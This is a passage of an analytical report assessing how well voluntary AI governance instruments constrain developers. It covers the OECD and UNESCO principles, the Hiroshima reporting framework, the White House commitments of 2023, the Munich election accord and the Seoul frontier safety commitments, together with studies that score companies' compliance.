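The first principle is that AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality. The second is that those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and fairness. Under the third, they should provide meaningful information about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a decision that harms them. The fourth is that systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. Under the fifth,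 organisations are accountable for all this and should keep records and manage risks at every stage.

The text often uses qualifications such as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art". These are sensible in a document that covers both spam filters and frontier models, but they leave each developer to judge how much is enough to meet the principles.

The five recommendations to governments are mostly about encouraging AI. They cover investment in research, access to data and computing power, a suitable policy environment, training for workers and international cooperation. Even the one on regulation is that governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". A government could follow most of this advice without requiring developers to give up anything.

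In May 2024 the OECD revised the text, partly in response to generative AI. It added references to misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked for more specific information about AI systems. The addition most relevant to frontier developers is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that "risk[s] causing undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. The revised text does not specify how a developer should demonstrate this or who should check.

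### A definition that became law

The clearest achievement of the recommendation is its definition of an AI system, which legislators have copied into binding texts. The OECD updated it in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, both of 2024, follow it closely:

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
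| What it is | "a machine-based system" | the same | the same |
| Aims | "explicit or implicit objectives" | the same | the same |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same | the same |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | the same | the same |
| Effect | outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | the same | outputs "may influence" them |
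| Autonomy | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | as in the OECD text |
| Change after release | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | a system "may exhibit" it | as in the OECD text |

The US Congress used a definition very close to the OECD's original wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which refers to a machine-based system with "human-defined objectives". California in 2024 and Texas in 2025 enacted definitions that resemble the OECD's newer version.

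The history of the EU act is better evidence of the OECD's influence than similar wording alone, which legislators might have reached independently. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques in an annex. The final act replaced the list with the OECD's approach, and its preamble says that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

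The EU also influenced the OECD. The OECD changed its definition a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the act, and describes 2023 as a "window of opportunity" for the update. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, and the Commission takes part in its work. The OECD therefore seems to have served partly as a place for European governments to agree on wording that the United States and Japan would also accept.

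A shared definition is useful to companies that sell software in several countries, because it reduces the risk that a product counts as AI in one and not in another. It matters most for borderline products, such as simple statistical tools, since frontier models clearly count as AI. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for frontier models depend on a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and on the amount of computation used in training, neither of which the OECD recommendation defines. European legislators decided what the makers of AI products must do, and the OECD's wording helps determine which products the act covers.

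### What the OECD's reviews count

The OECD reviewed the implementation of the principles in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In the latest review, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents at the time had one and three more were preparing one. The OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by the adherents and the European Union.

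Those figures work out to about 18 initiatives per adherent and seven per other jurisdiction. But adherents are mostly rich countries with large civil services, and would probably have had more AI policies anyway. The numbers also come from national officials, whom the OECD invites twice a year to report what their governments are doing, so diligent reporting makes a government look more active.

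Some of the policies are older than the principles, so they cannot be effects of them. As examples of transparency, the review cites a French law on government algorithms and the EU's data protection regulation, both adopted in 2016. These are evidence that the principles matched existing policy. The evidence of influence is stronger where governments cite the principles themselves. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, for instance, reported drawing on them in their national strategies.

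Even a strategy inspired by the principles may not affect developers. The review describes initiatives such as French support for small businesses that adopt AI, Australian doctoral scholarships and a Portuguese project that uses AI against illegal fishing. Other initiatives put duties on public bodies. Dutch authorities must assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights, and Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions. These rules could influence suppliers, since a public body may need information from the company that built the software. But the OECD counts a scholarship and a binding rule as one policy each, so no one can tell from the totals whether any developer changed its conduct.

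Most adherents that answered the OECD's questionnaire said that adhering had been useful, but some said they had struggled to turn broad principles into practical measures. The studies of working developers found the same problem. Several adherents considered the principles insufficient on their own and wanted regulation too. One said that more work might be needed to assess how effective the principles were, particularly against the risks of frontier systems.

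### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7, a group of seven large wealthy democracies, tried to reach developers more directly. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code sets out 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what systems can do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

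The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework. Companies answered 39 questions in seven areas: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency about their systems, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Their answers could be any length. The OECD publishes the answers but "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code.

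Organizations published 25 reports in 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that nine of the first 24 came from Japan and seven from the United States. Participants ranged from Microsoft to a preparatory school in South Korea.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD released a second version with a simpler format and separate questions for those who develop models, build applications on them or use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports that year, but only about 20 of the organisations named in the announcement had reported. The others may be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, although it had asked for them by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Ten of the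 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. No French organisation had reported in 2025, so a host government's encouragement may have helped.

The record of the larger model developers is uneven. The second column of this table draws on a list of contributors in Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*:

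| Developer | Helped to design the framework | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | apparently |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no, although it pledged to |
| Cohere | no | no | yes |
| Mistral AI | yes | no | no, although it pledged to |
| Meta | yes | no | no |
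| xAI | no | no | no |

The first round was open only to organisations from OECD countries, adherents and members of a related body, the Global Partnership on AI, so Chinese developers were not eligible. The framework therefore covered none of the companies behind the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta and Mistral did not report either, which is more telling because they had helped to design the questions. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the design task force had reported.

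### What readers of the reports found

In its analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and its summary of the findings describes a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The reports cannot establish either claim, because the companies volunteered to write them and nobody checked them. Showing a shift would also require comparing the reports with what the same companies disclosed earlier.

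Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and described safety tests without giving results such as error rates. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change. The questions were partly to blame, since many asked whether an organisation did something but not how. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the report's ten authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the findings hardly flatter those companies.)

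The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on its models. According to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30, the Korean school's to 14 and Anthropic's to ten. Length is a poor measure of openness, because Anthropic publishes long safety documents elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues nevertheless observed that companies under intense scrutiny may give less detail in such reports and direct readers to material they have chosen themselves.

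Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 companies to report, usually the people who had drafted the answers. The companies' motives for reporting included influencing regulators, reassuring business customers and attracting recruits. Many interviewees also said that preparing a report had helped departments to coordinate, a modest but plausible benefit. Some companies had mainly reorganised information that was already public. None of these accounts describes a company delaying a product or giving up a contract because of the code.

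At a meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of reports, and some objected strongly. In response, the researchers advise against simple scores, which might drive volunteers away. That risk is real, but a framework that keeps its volunteers by making them hard to compare gives up much of the pressure that reputation could put on them.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed, but both discuss misalignment at length. A company may also manage a risk without writing about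 it. Even so, the gap suggests that companies tend to disclose familiar risks when disclosure is voluntary. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

### UNESCO's wider membership

If principles work by creating a worldwide expectation, a text backed by more states should achieve more. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence provides a rough test. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021, so it began with more than four times as many governments as the OECD principles. The adopting states included China and Russia but not the United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

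UNESCO's text is longer than the OECD's and in places firmer. It covers 11 policy areas, from health to culture, and says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO's constitution also requires members to submit recommendations to their national authorities and report on what they have done. Yet China supported the text while running one of the world's largest systems of state surveillance. It is easier to get near-universal support for a prohibition when governments can agree to it without changing what they do.

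Countries put the text into practice mainly through a readiness assessment, in which they examine their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure with UNESCO's help. Several dozen countries have started or completed one. This may be more useful to a government with few AI specialists than another list of values, and the OECD's counts of strategies provide little information about such countries. But the assessment examines a state's preparedness, not how any developer tests or releases a model. In a Saudi Gazette report, a Saudi official praised UNESCO's assessment of the country and pointed to new Saudi guidance on generative AI, which was for people and organisations that use such tools.

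UNESCO also got eight companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Mastercard, to agree in February 2024 to apply its recommendation when designing and using AI. Microsoft was the only leading US developer of general-purpose AI among them, and it had published its own AI principles years earlier. We therefore cannot learn much from the agreement about whether UNESCO changed anything.

On this evidence, UNESCO's wider support among governments brought more assessments of governments but no visible increase in constraint on developers. The comparison is imperfect because the OECD's adherents are richer on average and had a head start of two and a half years. UNESCO may also help most in countries that are writing their first AI policies, and those policies will take time to show effects. But almost all the leading frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the support of 190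 other governments matters little to them unless those governments attach conditions to selling AI in their markets.

### Influence through lawmakers

The OECD and UNESCO texts look more successful as advice to lawmakers than as standards for developers. Governments wrote and accepted them, and governments report on them. The best evidence of their influence is that statutes and a treaty draw on the OECD's definition of an AI system. A developer that ignores the OECD's transparency principle faces no penalty, but one that breaks the transparency rules in the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the principles helped produce such rules, they constrained developers indirectly.

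There is little sign that the OECD principles led any reluctant government to regulate AI. The European Union and the United States have both accepted them since 2019, but the EU passed a comprehensive AI law while the US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises from frontier developers. The principles are compatible with either approach, which helps to explain why so many governments could accept them. The principles did give a common vocabulary to lawmakers who had already decided to act.

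Voluntary reporting might still lead to stronger rules. Saeri and colleagues point to climate disclosure, where companies first reported in inconsistent formats, then followed a common voluntary framework, and finally faced legal requirements. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison is imperfect because emissions are measured in tonnes, while the risk from an AI model has no agreed unit. The British cuts also followed a legal duty to report, which the Hiroshima framework does not impose.

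Bogen and colleagues suggest a milder step, in which governments count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI. Companies that sell to governments would then have a commercial reason to take part. xAI won its 2025 Pentagon agreement without filing a Hiroshima report.

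## The White House commitments of 2023

Dozens of governments support the OECD principles, but no company has signed them. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to make eight promises about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Nine more companies signed later. Two years later researchers published scores for all 16.

### Eight promises and 16 companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

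The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what the companies promised:

1. to have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous behaviour, which developers call red-teaming;
2. to work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and disloyal staff (anyone who copies the weights can run the model);
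4. to reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. to develop watermarks or other means of showing that audio or images came from AI;
6. to publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text sets no deadlines and assigns no one to check compliance. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything substantial, although their reports are also supposed to describe their red-teaming.

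The July text also limits any commitment that mentions particular models to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These commitments therefore covered no product on sale that day. If the frontier moves as companies release new models, a developer that stays behind the leaders never has to red-team its models.

That would have left several of the companies that joined in September with almost no obligation under the promise. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the second round, instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. A developer well behind GPT-4 would now have to test its next flagship model. Neither version covers a new model weaker than the company's best, even if millions of people use it.

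The September text is looser in other ways. Companies need to examine the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They need to share information only as far as their contracts allow, so a company could cite a confidentiality agreement to withhold it. The document does not make clear whether the new wording also applies to the first seven companies.

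### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text, and scored 16 companies on them, for a total of 480 scores. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team of four discussed the rest. The team accepted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

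The commitment on model weights has three indicators. Companies promised to store weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to limit access to people whose jobs require it. To pass the first indicator, a company had to describe controls around the weights themselves, not just general good practice in cybersecurity.

Anthropic passed the first indicator because it had described such controls, including some that require two people to act together. It passed the second because its scaling policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It failed the third because the policy discussed access management but did not state that the company restricted access to weights. Anthropic therefore scored two points out of three, or 67%, as did OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon and Google scored 33%.

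The average score for this commitment is 17% in the study's abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in its results table, with ten at zero. The difference arises because the table gives Palantir full marks by default, as a company that does not develop frontier models. Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look because Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the flagship models the study examined, so they had weights to protect only until release.

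The table below gives the results for each commitment, counting Palantir's default points.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
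| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The average company scored 53% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The high score for watermarking is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Half of the companies did not make audio or images with their flagship models, so the researchers automatically gave each of them all four watermarking points. Palantir also got three automatic points for model weights, which means seven of its 14 points were automatic. Excluding all 35 automatic points, the companies passed just under half of the remaining indicators.

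### Why the scores measure disclosure

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it and published nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company may have good reason not to publicise how it guards its weights. OpenAI, for example, got no point for detecting insider threats, but the source listed beside that score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests the company was doing something about the problem.

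A point does not prove good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to advertise their models.

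Public disclosure is a better guide to conduct for some commitments than for others. A company can protect its model weights without disclosing how, but a public reward scheme for reporting problems only works if people know about it. The eight zeros for outside reporting are therefore better evidence of inaction than the ten for model weights, although a company may invite selected researchers privately. The sixth commitment is a promise to publish, so a company that doesn't publish the reports fails to keep it. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as biological weapons.

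Companies' own accounts of their compliance were not much help. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven companies for evidence in 2024, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and on outside reporting. The two assessments broadly agree, but both rely on what companies chose to disclose.

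### What the early signatories' lead can mean

Scores for the companies' conduct in 2024 cannot show whether the commitments changed it. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before they signed, nor did they score companies that had not signed, such as xAI or Mistral, for comparison. They also gave some points for practices that predate the commitments. Adobe got one for co-founding the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes labels showing where an image came from, in 2019. OpenAI got one for a bug bounty programme that it launched in April 2023.

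The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the Forum's six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were the first seven signatories without Inflection.

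Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September group's average. This is a reason to doubt that signing early improved a company's score, but Inflection is only one company, and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

The Forum's members are mostly the companies with the largest AI budgets and the most public attention. They employ people to write safety documents, and the White House wrote the first text with frontier developers like them in mind. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. This would be a selection effect, which the data cannot rule out.

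Membership also raises a company's score directly, because the researchers generally counted it as evidence for two of the indicators on information sharing. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only slightly, from 34 percentage points to 30.

The Forum may be the best candidate for a real effect of the commitments. The second commitment asks companies to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum five days after the White House ceremony. Five days is too short to set up an association, so the companies must have been planning it while they discussed the commitments. The wording may therefore describe what they already intended to do.

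### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues first recommend that commitments precisely define both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The 2023 commitments include red-teaming but don't specify how much. They also include protecting children, which could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots. The researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as meeting a commitment, which is partly why they disagreed at first on almost a quarter of the scores.

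They also want commitments to fit each company's role. It made little sense to ask companies that mostly don't build models to guard model weights. In September 2024 the Biden administration obtained a separate set of promises about sexual images made without consent, and this time Meta and Microsoft took on different duties suited to the platforms they run.

Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify compliance. Companies might, for example, publish reports six months after signing that list what they did about each commitment. Wang and colleagues hope such reports would also clarify what companies changed because of their promises, but they would do so only if the companies described what they had been doing before they signed.

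More precise commitments would probably attract fewer signatories. A company that expects to fail a clear test has a reason not to sign, whereas almost any company can promise to "advance privacy". A shorter list could still be more useful, because outsiders would learn something from which companies were missing.

### The Munich accord on elections

A second group of companies made eight promises at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that the companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 companies, ten of which had also made the White House commitments. Other signatories, such as TikTok, X and Snap, run platforms where deceptive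 content spreads.

The signatories promised to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, and detect and respond to deceptive content. They also promised to work with one another, be open with the public about their policies, consult outside experts and help voters recognise fakes.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by a law and policy institute at New York University, examined three occasions when companies could report their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories, and 85% of them gave him some information. That September, fewer than half of the companies supplied an update for the accord's website. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 companies, and 12 replied. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and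 TikTok. When companies reported, they covered about two thirds of the eight promises on average.

The reviewers rated each promise as met, partly met, or not met/not reported. As the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains, they assumed that companies were telling the truth and did not check their claims against outside information. Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5% of the lowest ratings. Each company's overall result was its best rating from the three opportunities.

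A company's rating could therefore change when its conduct did not. Google's update for the accord's website mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and earned "partially met" for public education. Its letter to Warner described election information panels and a €25 million contribution, and earned the top rating. In the Brennan Center's (2025) ratings of individual companies, Adobe only partly met the promise to detect deceptive content. Adobe had told Warner that it did not yet consider detection tools accurate enough and was concentrating on records of where content came from. The rating does not distinguish this reasoned disagreement about method from neglect.

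The companies' silence counts against them more here than in the White House study, because people asked them directly, more than once, and they had promised "transparency to the public." But like that study, the review has no baseline or control group. The Brennan Center acknowledges that nobody has directly shown that AI fakes decided a major election in 2024. This cannot count as a success for the accord without evidence of how much deceptive content the signatories stopped, or of what they would have done without the accord.

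The Brennan Center's recommendations go further than those of Wang and colleagues. Signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. The fund would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, a safeguard that companies' own transparency reports lack.

### After the change of administration

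President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the White House commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order was binding and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

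Trump did not cancel the voluntary commitments, and under their own terms they continue until regulation replaces them. It is debatable whether that has happened. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which overlaps with the commitments on testing and reporting but not with those on bias or cancer research. The 2023 text does not specify whether a state law is enough to replace the commitments, or whether they can lapse one at a time.

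The first visible retreat from the commitments came in March 2025, when Anthropic removed them from its website. It appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. After the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, spotted the change, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour the commitments (People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)). Outside scrutiny prompted this assurance but produced no evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

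Wang and colleagues published their study five months after the deletion but still recommended Anthropic's page for tracking its promises as a model for other companies. The page still exists, and in the July 2026 version Anthropic links its red-teaming and information sharing to the G7's Hiroshima code and to the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. The practices have evidently continued after the company removed its public reference to the White House text. They may never have depended on that text, or later pledges and laws may have replaced it.

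No federal office took responsibility for checking the 2023 commitments. In September 2026, the Trump administration obtained its own set, this time with plans for independent audits. Of the six companies on Duball's list, all but xAI had already signed Biden's commitments.

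## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The White House commitments of 2023, the previous large pledge, had set no deadlines. The companies also promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be too severe to accept, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below it. Governments at the summit issued a separate declaration.

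### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more signed later: the American companies Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government last added names to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

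AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered commitments. In the first four, a company promises to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

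Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft, and judge whether they reduce the risk enough. If they don't, it has to stop. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls such promises "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts his argument that they let companies prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is close.

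The remaining commitments are about accountability. Companies promised to keep improving their methods, give named people responsibility and resources, publish how they are carrying out the pledge, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking it. They also reaffirmed red-teaming, watermarking and the rest of the White House list in almost the same words.

The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each may withhold commercially sensitive information and sets its own thresholds, although the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that none of its models are covered.

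Companies may also change their approach if they announce the change and give their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its framework openly and still say that it is keeping the pledge, though doing so silently would break it. It is less clear whether the clause lets a company drop the promise to stop, because only its approach to meeting the commitments may "evolve".

### Who published a framework

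Three of the signatories had frameworks before the summit. Anthropic developed the first with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and published it in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered nine more frameworks. Several of the nine, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, appeared in the ten days before the Paris summit. Companies that had gone years without a framework are unlikely to have finished one so close together by chance, so the deadline very probably caused them to publish when they did.

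| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months but took six, and released the final version in August 2025. Publishing something was also not the same as keeping the whole promise. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 had fallen short on at least one part of it, including Meta, which had published, as well as xAI and Mistral.

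Zhang and colleagues first reported in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise to publish. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six, because it counts IBM and Samsung as having published. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight seems the fairer count, because neither document sets out how the company would manage severe risks from a frontier model, as the signatories had pledged to do.

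The number of frameworks has hardly changed since the deadline. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and twelve that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and after the summit there was no later deadline at which a missing framework would embarrass them.

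The Index also allows a rough comparison between signatories and companies that never signed. For safety frameworks, Z.ai, a signatory, received a D-minus, the same grade as Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral, also a signatory, received an F, as did DeepSeek, which did not sign. On this evidence, signing without producing a framework earned a company no better grade than not signing. Z.ai's chief executive has also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so reluctance to sign evidently does not explain the company's low grade.

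The Chinese companies face some oversight at home. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI model to the public, and 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. But the rules mostly concern content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

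### SaferAI's scores

A framework is only useful to outsiders if they can tell from it what the company will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined all twelve for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, meaning how a company finds out what could go wrong;
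- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk it accepts and how it measures it;
- risk treatment, meaning its safeguards;
- risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the matter. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

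| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
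| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is so high. The nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A more useful comparison is a hypothetical framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could have promised much more without devising any new provisions.

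The ranking should be read with caution, partly because SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study also covers only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company gets no credit for good practices it left out and full credit for promises it does not keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may be more careful, but it is also easier for a company to promise an annual external audit, as G42 did, if it is unlikely to build a model that would make the audit awkward.

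The most important criticism is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the point where the company would have to pause. No one can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Under OpenAI's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" have no agreed measure. Such vague wording also falls short of the Seoul text, under which outsiders, or at least the company itself, should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

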